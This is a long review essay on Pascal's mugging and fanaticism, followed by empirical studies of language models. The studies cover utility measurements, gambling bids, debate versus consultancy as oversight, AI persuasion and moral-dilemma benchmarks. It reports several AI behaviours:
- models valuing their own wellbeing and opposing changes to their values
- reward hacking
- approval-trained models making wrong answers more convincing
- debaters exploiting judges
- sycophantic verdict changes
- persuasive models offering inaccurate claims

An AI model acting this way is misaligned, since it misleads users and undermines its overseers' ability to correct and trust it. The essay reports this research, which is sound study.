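Bankman-Fried's answer was not a simple mistake in reasoning, because every alternative also has an unpleasant result. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021), Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

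Someone who accepts every swap and stands by the result is reckless, in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, because they will give up any guaranteed good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something large enough. Someone who refuses to swap at some point is timid, because they pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to reject transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the last but the final one is not better than the first. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two faults. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper at home for fear of a car accident on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because a lottery ticket might win.

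Philosophers call the reckless position *fanaticism*. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in a 2022 paper, partly with an argument like the one about the tickets. If a large enough increase in a reward can always make up for a slight reduction in its probability, then a series of such trades leads from a guaranteed good to a tiny chance of a vast one.

He also argued that people who reject fanaticism would have to let irrelevant facts influence them. Suppose you are choosing between certainly saving one life and a tiny chance of creating a vast number of happy lives, and you judge each option by the total value of history that would result. You don't know how well life went in ancient Egypt, and nothing you do can change it. With certain kinds of uncertainty about this, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some, so refusing it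 seems irrational. An opponent of fanaticism might therefore have to choose the long shot today while knowing that they would switch to the safe option if they learned all about ancient Egypt, whatever the facts turned out to be.

These are serious problems for opponents of fanaticism, but they don't make the mugger's offer more attractive. A fanatic can also refuse it. Fanaticism implies that some reward would justify acting on a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of getting it, but the chance that a stranger who promises that reward will deliver it may be smaller.

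Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a consistent formal rule. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), his reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. Most people escape the mugger this way. But someone who sets the theory aside whenever they dislike its result also needs good judgment about when it has broken down.

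### Limiting how good an outcome can be

The oldest remedy comes from the St. Petersburg game, which mathematicians have discussed for three centuries. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first toss contributes ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected value, the second contributes ¼ × $4 = $1, and every later toss adds another dollar. The expected value is therefore infinite, but people usually offer only a few dollars to play.

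Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that the value of money rises with its logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth is equally good. The game is then worth only $4 to someone with no other money. But this does not solve the general problem, because if the prize for heads on toss *n* is e^(2ⁿ) dollars, its logarithm doubles with each toss and the expected utility is infinite.

A complete solution along these lines needs a bounded utility function, which sets a ceiling on how good any outcome can be. If nothing could be worth more than a billion happy days to Pascal, a promise with a credence of one in 10 quadrillion would be worth at most a ten-millionth of a day. The drawback is timidity when things are already good. If a civilisation had reached 99.9999% of the maximum, no improvement, however vast, could justify an additional two-in-a-million risk of losing everything. If there is also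 a limit on how bad things can be, people close to that limit should take extreme gambles, because their situation could hardly get worse. How close anyone is to either limit may also depend on lives in remote places and times, including ancient Egypt.

### Ignoring tiny chances

A simpler response is to treat any probability below some threshold, such as one in a trillion, as zero. This stops Bostrom's mugger, but the result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Every particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability far below one in a trillion, though one of them is certain to occur. Small risks also add up. If a million drivers each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, about one person will die.

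Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, adds that rounding tiny probabilities to zero makes people indifferent between a tiny risk of killing one person and the same risk of killing a billion. He wants AI systems to obey absolute constraints, such as a ban on killing, but they could not act if every minute risk of killing counted. He proposes rounding the expected seriousness of the violation instead of its probability. The tiny risk of killing one person while driving to a supermarket then rounds to zero, but the same risk of killing a billion people may not.

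Barrington's machine would refuse to commit murder for a mugger, however much he promised, but it could still give him its wallet. Giving away a wallet normally violates no duty, and when the options' rounded violations of duty are equal, the machine chooses between them by ordinary expected value.

### Doubting claims of vast influence

A listener can instead build scepticism into their starting beliefs, or priors. If *N* is enormous, hardly anyone can decide the fate of *N* people, so the probability that a particular person can do so should be at most about 1/*N*. This is the bottom row of the table above, where no promise makes it worth paying the mugger. This penalty on large claims does little harm when the effects are of an ordinary size. A chemist who thinks she has found a drug that will save a million lives starts with odds of a million to one against her, but good experiments can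 provide more than enough evidence to overcome them.

If a reasoner gives the mugger's claim a low enough prior probability, no evidence could make it believable. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines a shabby stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. The listener gives the offer a one in a googolplex chance of being true and refuses. The stranger then snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. The listener must still conclude that the offer is false, because hallucination, with a probability of perhaps one in 10²⁰, remains an overwhelmingly more probable explanation. It seems wrong that a reasoner could never learn that such a claim is true, even from a demonstration that would convince everyone else.

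### Dropping extreme moral theories

Vast stakes can also come from a moral theory. Someone who is unsure which theory is right might evaluate an action by multiplying the value each theory gives it by their credence in that theory, then adding the results. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) shows how an unlikely theory can dominate this calculation. Its example is a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person. The left room has four registered residents, with a 50% chance that they are still inside.

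| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| A strict duty to save anyone in visible danger | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted total | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot chooses the right room because of a theory it almost entirely rejects. Szabo and colleagues prove that the weighted-sum method always allows this. However low a credence one picks, some theory held at or below it could dominate all the others.

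They propose two alternatives. A trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest evaluations of each action, up to a set share of the total credence at each end. With a share of 10%, the robot drops the strict duty and goes left. A weighted median limits extreme evaluations even more, so no theory with a small credence can dominate it. But it ignores high stakes altogether when one theory has more than half the credence. A robot that was 51% sure that animals don't matter would give no weight to their suffering, even if the other 49% of its credence went to theories on which that suffering was a catastrophe.

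Neither method would have protected Bostrom's Pascal. He is completely confident in one moral theory, and the tiny probability he assigns concerns a fact about the mugger, so there is no extreme theory to remove.

### Whether ability makes a better victim

A more capable reasoner may be easier to mug because it is more consistent. Many people say they believe in expected value but abandon it when the answer is strange, which protects them from the mugger. A machine that follows the rule in strange cases as well as familiar ones, such as insurance, lacks that protection. The mugger also exploits intellectual honesty. He gets Pascal to name a credence by reminding him that everyone is fallible. This would not work on someone who stubbornly insisted that the chance was zero.

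A more capable reasoner can also think of more far-fetched possibilities, so it may be drawn into such bets without a mugger. As the selection model of arguments in the previous section suggests, someone who compares thousands of options and picks the one that looks best will often pick one whose value they have badly overestimated. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour replaces magic with ordinary arguments about human extinction. His mugger asks Pascal to buy a pint because the £2 might allow the pub, which is also a vaccine company, to prevent a plague. Pascal's credence in the whole story is only 10⁻¹⁵. But if humanity survived for another billion years with a billion people alive at any time, there would be 10¹⁸ more years of life, so buying the pint would add 1,000 years of life in expectation.

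However, ability should also improve a reasoner's priors. A liar can easily add a few zeros to a promise. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that someone who could destroy vast populations with little effort would have good reason to ask for more than five dollars. Once the number is too large for the listener to check, naming a larger one adds no evidence. A careful reasoner would therefore avoid Pascal's mistake of assigning the same credence to every promise.

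Such a reasoner would also notice that paying attracts muggers. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced AI might change its own goals so that it would never want to give in to a mugger or blackmailer. If others could see the change, they would have no reason to threaten the AI. Blackmail might be hard to define precisely enough, though, because a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays is also making a demand.

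This defence works better against Yudkowsky's mugger than against Bostrom's. A threat that nobody makes does the machine no harm, so deterring threats can be worthwhile even by its original goals. But a machine that commits to refusing promises gives up its tiny chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If its values are unbounded and its credence does not fall fast enough as the promised reward grows, that chance is worth more than all the wallets it could lose. Deterrence also doesn't help with long shots that involve no other agent, such as speculative research.

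In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell, a friend advises Pascal to allow for the chance that he has miscalculated his expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him plan against future muggings. Greater ability may help a reasoner estimate such errors better, but the bias blind spot suggests that in people it often does not.

Whether reasoning ability protects someone from the mugger depends mainly on what they value and on how their credence in a promise changes with its size. Becoming more consistent makes someone with bounded values harder to mug, but it makes someone easier to mug if their values are unbounded and their credence falls slowly as the promises grow.

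### What language models' preferences look like

AI researchers have begun to measure whether language models have values of the kind a mugger could exploit. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They then looked for scores that would predict the choices. Each outcome *x* had an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability that a model would prefer *x* to *y* was

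*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better this formula fits, the more the model's choices resemble those of someone with stable values.

The fit improved with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The larger models were more decisive, and fewer than 1% of their preferences among three outcomes were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Expected-utility theory requires the rating of a lottery to equal the probability-weighted average of the ratings of its possible results, and the larger models came closer to this. This was true even when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as when it rated a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and victories by individual candidates.

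More capable models also tended to value a step towards an outcome in proportion to how likely that step was to produce it. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The models' values also became more similar to one another as scale increased. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models learned from overlapping data, though someone who expects intelligent minds to converge on moral truth might welcome the result. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models' preferences were less favourable to coercive power, but more opposed to future changes in their own values. When the researchers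 trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell.

These results support one premise of the amplification hypothesis, that more capable systems follow expected-utility theory more closely. They do not show that such systems are fanatical, because a perfectly consistent system can have bounded utilities. The researchers fitted utility curves of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the quantity of a good, and these often matched the models' choices very well. On such a curve, multiplying the number of lives by ten always adds the same amount of utility, so only an extraordinarily large promise can outweigh a tiny probability. But a logarithm is unbounded, and 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would be enough. Nobody knows whether the curve holds for quantities far beyond those in the experiment. Forced choices between two short descriptions may also reveal little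 about how a model would act with something at stake.

### How models gamble

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Most of the answers resembled those people give. At the higher temperature, 26 models gave a finite sum, and the median was $10. At the lower temperature, 25 did, and the median was $20.

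The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if none of them landed heads. The expected value is then exactly $21. At each temperature, the researchers classed at least 25 of the 28 models as tracking this value rather than staying cautiously below it. More than half of the $21 comes from games that reach the eleventh toss, which happens only once in 1,024 games on average. Most of the models were therefore willing to pay the full expected value of very unlikely prizes once that value was finite.

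Their caution in the original game was also inconsistent. The unlimited game always pays at least as much as the shortened one, yet judging from the figures for the higher temperature, at least 11 models bid more for the shortened one. A person who thought the prizes were too improbable to matter would not do this. The low bids may instead reflect what the models had learned about how people usually answer a famous puzzle.

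When Huang and colleagues told the models to calculate the expected value first, the number of models that gave an infinite bid rose from two or three to five. Telling the models to imagine being human made some of their answers more cautious but did not change most of the response patterns in the modified games. The researchers had excluded several weaker models because those models could not calculate the game's expected value, so we can learn little from the results about how ability affects these choices.

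Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models a choice between a sure sum and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses between £0.20 and £12. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble on at least 94% of trials when it had the higher expected value and on at most 10% when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled, whichever option had the higher expected value. People typically give losses about twice the weight of equal gains, whereas the models gave them between 0.9 and 1.6 times the weight.

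Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each result would feel. When a model rated one result at a time, it rated small sums almost the same as large ones. Two models rated several results together, and their ratings rose nearly in proportion to the money. A mugger would want the victim to judge in the second way, by comparing the wallet with the promised reward, because someone who feels much the same about a large gain and a vast one has little reason to pay more for a chance at the vast one.

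None of these three studies presented a model with a mugger's offer. The gambles in Marks and Vollberg's study all had a 50% chance of success, and Mazeika and colleagues' test of expected utility did not involve astronomical rewards. The St. Petersburg game is the closest to a mugging, but its player knows the probability of every prize, whereas the mugger's victim must decide how much less to believe him each time he raises his offer.

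## Debate and persuasion experiments: whether arguing outpaces judging

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger gets Pascal's wallet by argument alone, because Pascal cannot find the flaw in his reasoning. If skill at producing arguments usually grows faster than skill at judging them, capable reasoners will often be in Pascal's position. One influential psychological theory implies that people have some protection against this, because they are better at judging other people's arguments than at making their own.

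### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011, and at greater length in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), that people evolved the ability to reason in order to argue with one another. A speaker needs reasons to convince listeners who don't already trust her. The useful reasons are those that favour her side, and they can often be weak, since she can look for better ones if somebody objects. Listeners who accepted weak reasons would be easy to exploit. The theory therefore predicts that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but fairly demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's.

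Some of the evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Solvers must pick only the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved a version of this puzzle, compared with 75% of groups.

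A 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues more directly separated producing arguments from evaluating them. People justified their answers to logic problems, then assessed arguments that supposedly came from other participants, though one was their own. Of the people who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it supported a wrong answer.

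The main objection is that people are also biased when they evaluate arguments. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found research more convincing when its results supported their own view. Deans-Browne and Singmann reported in 2026 that people's prior beliefs affect their judgments of everyday arguments more than the quality of the arguments does. Mercier and Sperber can reply that people who dislike a conclusion start composing answers to it, so the bias still comes from producing arguments. But if so, their theory predicts fair evaluation mainly from listeners who have not yet taken a side.

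The success of groups on the Wason selection task may not carry over to philosophy. Someone who sees why the 7 card matters can prove it to the rest of the group in a sentence, but nobody can prove a theory of ethics that way.

### One advocate or two

AI researchers can study arguing and judging separately by giving the two jobs to different parties. In *debate*, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually assign the model the wrong answer about half the time.

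Persuasion outruns judgment if better arguing makes the judge less accurate. Suppose that a judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability *a* when it is correct and *b* when it is wrong. If each happens half the time,

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*) / 2

A more persuasive consultant raises both *a* and *b*. The judge becomes more accurate only if *a* rises faster than *b*, and less accurate if *b* rises faster. In a debate the judge cannot accept both answers, so the evidence of harm is that judges choose the correct answer less often than they would without the debate, or less often as the debaters improve.

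Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. The judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see.

A model's skill at arguing could exceed a human's ability to judge its arguments, a weaker model's ability, or its own. If people or weaker models cannot judge the arguments well, they will supervise the model badly. If the model cannot judge its own arguments, it may also mislead itself when it reflects on its values.

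### When people are the judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and judged again. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of their participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

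| Topic | Set-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific and technological developments | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific and technological developments | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy did not. The second experiment is the weaker evidence. Its debate group started ten points below its consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so chance could explain the difference in final scores.

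The COVID-19 results also show how hearing a single advocate can fail to make judges more accurate. Among judges who began on the other side, consultants persuaded 75% when arguing for the correct answer and 51% when arguing for the wrong one, so the judges could tell good cases from bad ones to some extent. But most judges had started with the right answer, so consultants arguing for the wrong one had more people to convert. Across all sessions, support for the consultant's answer rose by 22 points when that answer was correct (from 62% to 84%) and by 24 points when it was wrong (from 39% to 63%).

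People with mainstream views suffered most from this. They gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Rahman and colleagues also found that consultancy made these people more confident in wrong answers they already held. The sceptics did slightly better in debates, but the difference could be due to chance.

Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues let each person in a group vote after a debate and weighted the votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In the groups that held a discussion after the debate, individual accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Mercier and Sperber would expect people to benefit from exchanging reasons, which did not happen here. However, the discussions lasted ten minutes at most, and the question was about facts that nobody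 in the group could prove.

### Persuasion in conversation

Outside such experiments, people often hear only one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table compares their change in agreement with that of a control group that chatted about something non-political.

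| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It may have helped a little, although the improvement could be due to chance. Making the AI write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before replying removed its advantage. The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was.

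Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade listeners a little further, or listeners might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing. This last possibility resembles the search for weak spots in intuition, except that the listener unknowingly selects the argument.

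This is worrying because listeners seem to have been almost unable to discount false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (*r* = 0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes of mind.

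These conversations do not show that people ended up with worse opinions, because the policy questions had no agreed answers. Some of the models were also more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

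*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's group published in *Science*, examined how models' accuracy changes as they become more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its prompt did so by up to 27%. Making a model larger or letting it tailor its case to the listener mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by making them offer more information, but that information tended to be less accurate.

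Accuracy may have declined because a model under pressure to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones, so the decline does not show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. But listeners did not penalise inaccurate claims, so nothing in the conversation discouraged them. Arguing clearly outpaced judging here, and greater general intelligence in the model was not the main cause.

### Training models on approval

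Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported a related problem in 2024. They trained language models on reading-comprehension and programming tasks using human feedback, a common method that rewards answers people approve of. Evaluators had only a few minutes to check each answer. The training made the models' wrong answers more convincing but did not make the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

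Since then, researchers have tried to make approval harder to win by training models in debates, where an opponent can expose a bad answer. Carro and colleagues summarise mixed results. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on another model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

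### Weaker models as judges

Developers would like to use models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues had eight language models judge the same kind of debate about scientific and technological developments. All eight scored lower than the debaters on standard benchmarks. The table shows results for six of them when they were given no instructions about what to believe.

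| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open-weight model, answered most questions correctly at the start but did no better than chance after reading both sides' arguments. The more capable judges had less to gain, because they had probably learned the relevant facts in training.

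The researchers also told some judges to hold a false belief about the topic unless the debate gave them strong enough reasons to change it. Debate helped some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because a judge that stuck to the false belief may have been playing its assigned role rather than failing to recognise a good argument.

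Panels of judges did not reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. Wrong answers may therefore have been more persuasive than right ones, although the difference was uncertain. If copies of one model share a blind spot, adding more copies adds votes for the same error. In mixed panels of different models, judges with wrong answers gave in more often than judges with right ones.

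Legal disputes are closer to philosophical ones, because competent people can disagree about them after hearing every argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting as judges of 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. In each appeal at least one of the real judges had dissented. Four models wrote the arguments, and all of them except GPT-4o also served as judges. Each advocate appeared on both sides of the cases. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases that two advocates win against each other in *n* trials, a judge's persuadability is

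*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

A judge would score 0 if the choice of advocate never affected its decisions, and 0.5 if it always sided with the same advocate. Every judge was persuadable to some degree. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive, it won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

A low score can mean that a judge reaches its verdicts independently, or that it cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and chooses roughly at random. GPT-5 nano had the lowest average score when it did almost no reasoning, but it reversed 58% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. Suttle and Lillis therefore added a one-sided test, in which each model first decided a case from the facts and then read an argument for the other party. In some trials, it also saw its own earlier answer.

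| Judge | Changed its verdict after the argument | Changed its verdict after the argument and its own earlier answer | Changed its verdict when two opposing arguments swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 78% | 31% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 74% | 46% | 24% |
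| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% | 26% |

The larger models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were much harder to sway with a single argument than the same companies' smaller models. This supports the protection hypothesis, since the more capable models kept their positions when given only the opposing argument. But size alone was not enough, because DeepSeek Reasoner and Qwen3-32B, which the researchers also counted as large, switched positions most of the time.

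Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also surprisingly easy to persuade once its own first verdict appeared in the conversation. The argument then looked like a user disagreeing with it, and Suttle and Lillis attribute the change to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users. Such a model may have good judgment but fail to use it when someone seems displeased.

Real judges had split on these cases, so changing a verdict was not necessarily a mistake. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was stronger in only 100 of them. Both rated GPT-5.1 as the best advocate overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it as the worst.

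### A model against itself

GPT-5.1 wrote every argument in the one-sided test, so its row in the table shows how often it changed its verdict when a copy of itself argued against that verdict. It did so 17% of the time, or 19% with less reasoning. Its arguments overturned most of the smaller models' verdicts, but it usually resisted such arguments itself. This suggests that its judging was not far behind its arguing, though perhaps it just tended to keep its verdicts however good the argument was.

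According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges with access to the same information as the debaters could be less accurate after a debate than when they answered directly. This happened, for example, when the judge and the debaters were the same model.

Models are also inconsistent judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) tested 13 models on pairs of answers to 650 questions, showing each pair in both orders. When the answers were close in quality, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. People did worse, contradicting themselves about a third of the time on complex tasks. Models became more consistent when they first wrote down their criteria. An inconsistent choice between two nearly equal answers does little harm by itself, but it matters more if an AI generates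 many arguments and keeps the one it prefers, as in the earlier model of choosing the most convincing argument.

The strongest evidence is for a gap between how well models argue and how well humans judge, at least when the human hears only one side. The gap also appears when some weaker models are the judges, and hearing both sides did not close it for Gemma. Whether a model's skill at arguing outgrows its own skill at judging is largely untested. To test this, researchers would need to train a model to argue better and then check whether it had also become better at spotting bad arguments, including its own.

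### Moral questions without an answer key

Nearly all of the debate experiments used questions with known answers, which moral questions lack. The exception is an earlier experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*. It used 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers first asked four models for their own views and dropped any question that a model answered differently when it was reworded. The models then debated each other on both sides of every remaining question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

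All four models won more often when they argued for the view they had expressed beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared those views. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each took. Since language models often have similar values, a debater arguing for its own view would often have been arguing for the judge's view too.

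A separate comparison makes the first explanation less likely. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's own view and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the argument against the model's view clearer and more relevant. The models therefore seem to have argued at least as well for positions they did not hold, yet they lost more often when defending them.

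When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's own view and let the model choose a side, it often switched to the side the judge would like. It rarely switched when they gave no description of the judge.

If the judge's prior view decides most moral debates, better arguments will make little difference to the result. The same could happen with human judges, which would undermine the hope that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write.

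## Language models on moral dilemmas: what changes with scale and longer reasoning

Most leading language models can now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a model can think about a moral problem at length without an opponent or a judge. If intelligence protects machines from philosophical error, models' moral judgments should improve with greater capability and with longer reasoning. But the judgments might only become different, or stay the same and be better written. Researchers have no answer key for moral dilemmas, so they compare a model's answers with experts' lists of what matters, with its own answers to reworded versions of the question, and with other models' answers.

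### Naming considerations and using them

For *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025), 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each checklist has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3, and a language model decides which criteria a response meets.

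The checklists are designed to assess reasoning, not conclusions. For 30 of the dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote careful analyses of about 500 words defending opposite conclusions. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the benchmark does not favour either conclusion, and even good human answers fall far short of full marks. Neither a language model's size nor its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted its results, which counts against the idea that moral reasoning improves automatically with general ability.

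In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimates models because it gives them a different task from the experts'. They asked models to write checklists too, and measured how much of the experts' checklists the models' checklists covered in 100 cases.

| Model | Coverage by the model's checklist | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
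| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The last four models are far smaller and older than the first three. They listed nearly as many of the experts' considerations, but their ordinary answers scored about 10 to 18 points lower. More capable models may therefore be better at using moral considerations in an answer, even if they don't know many more of them. However, listing considerations may be too easy a test. A long checklist has many chances to match an expert's point, and Llama 3.2 3B scored almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

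Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were not as general as the benchmark itself required. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, more than the gap between most of the large and small models.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote that paper, distinguishes reasoning well about a single case from making judgments that fit together across many cases. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he considers the first ability solved or solvable for written cases but thinks models are weaker at the second. He notes that they can easily produce an ad hoc justification for any side of a particular problem.

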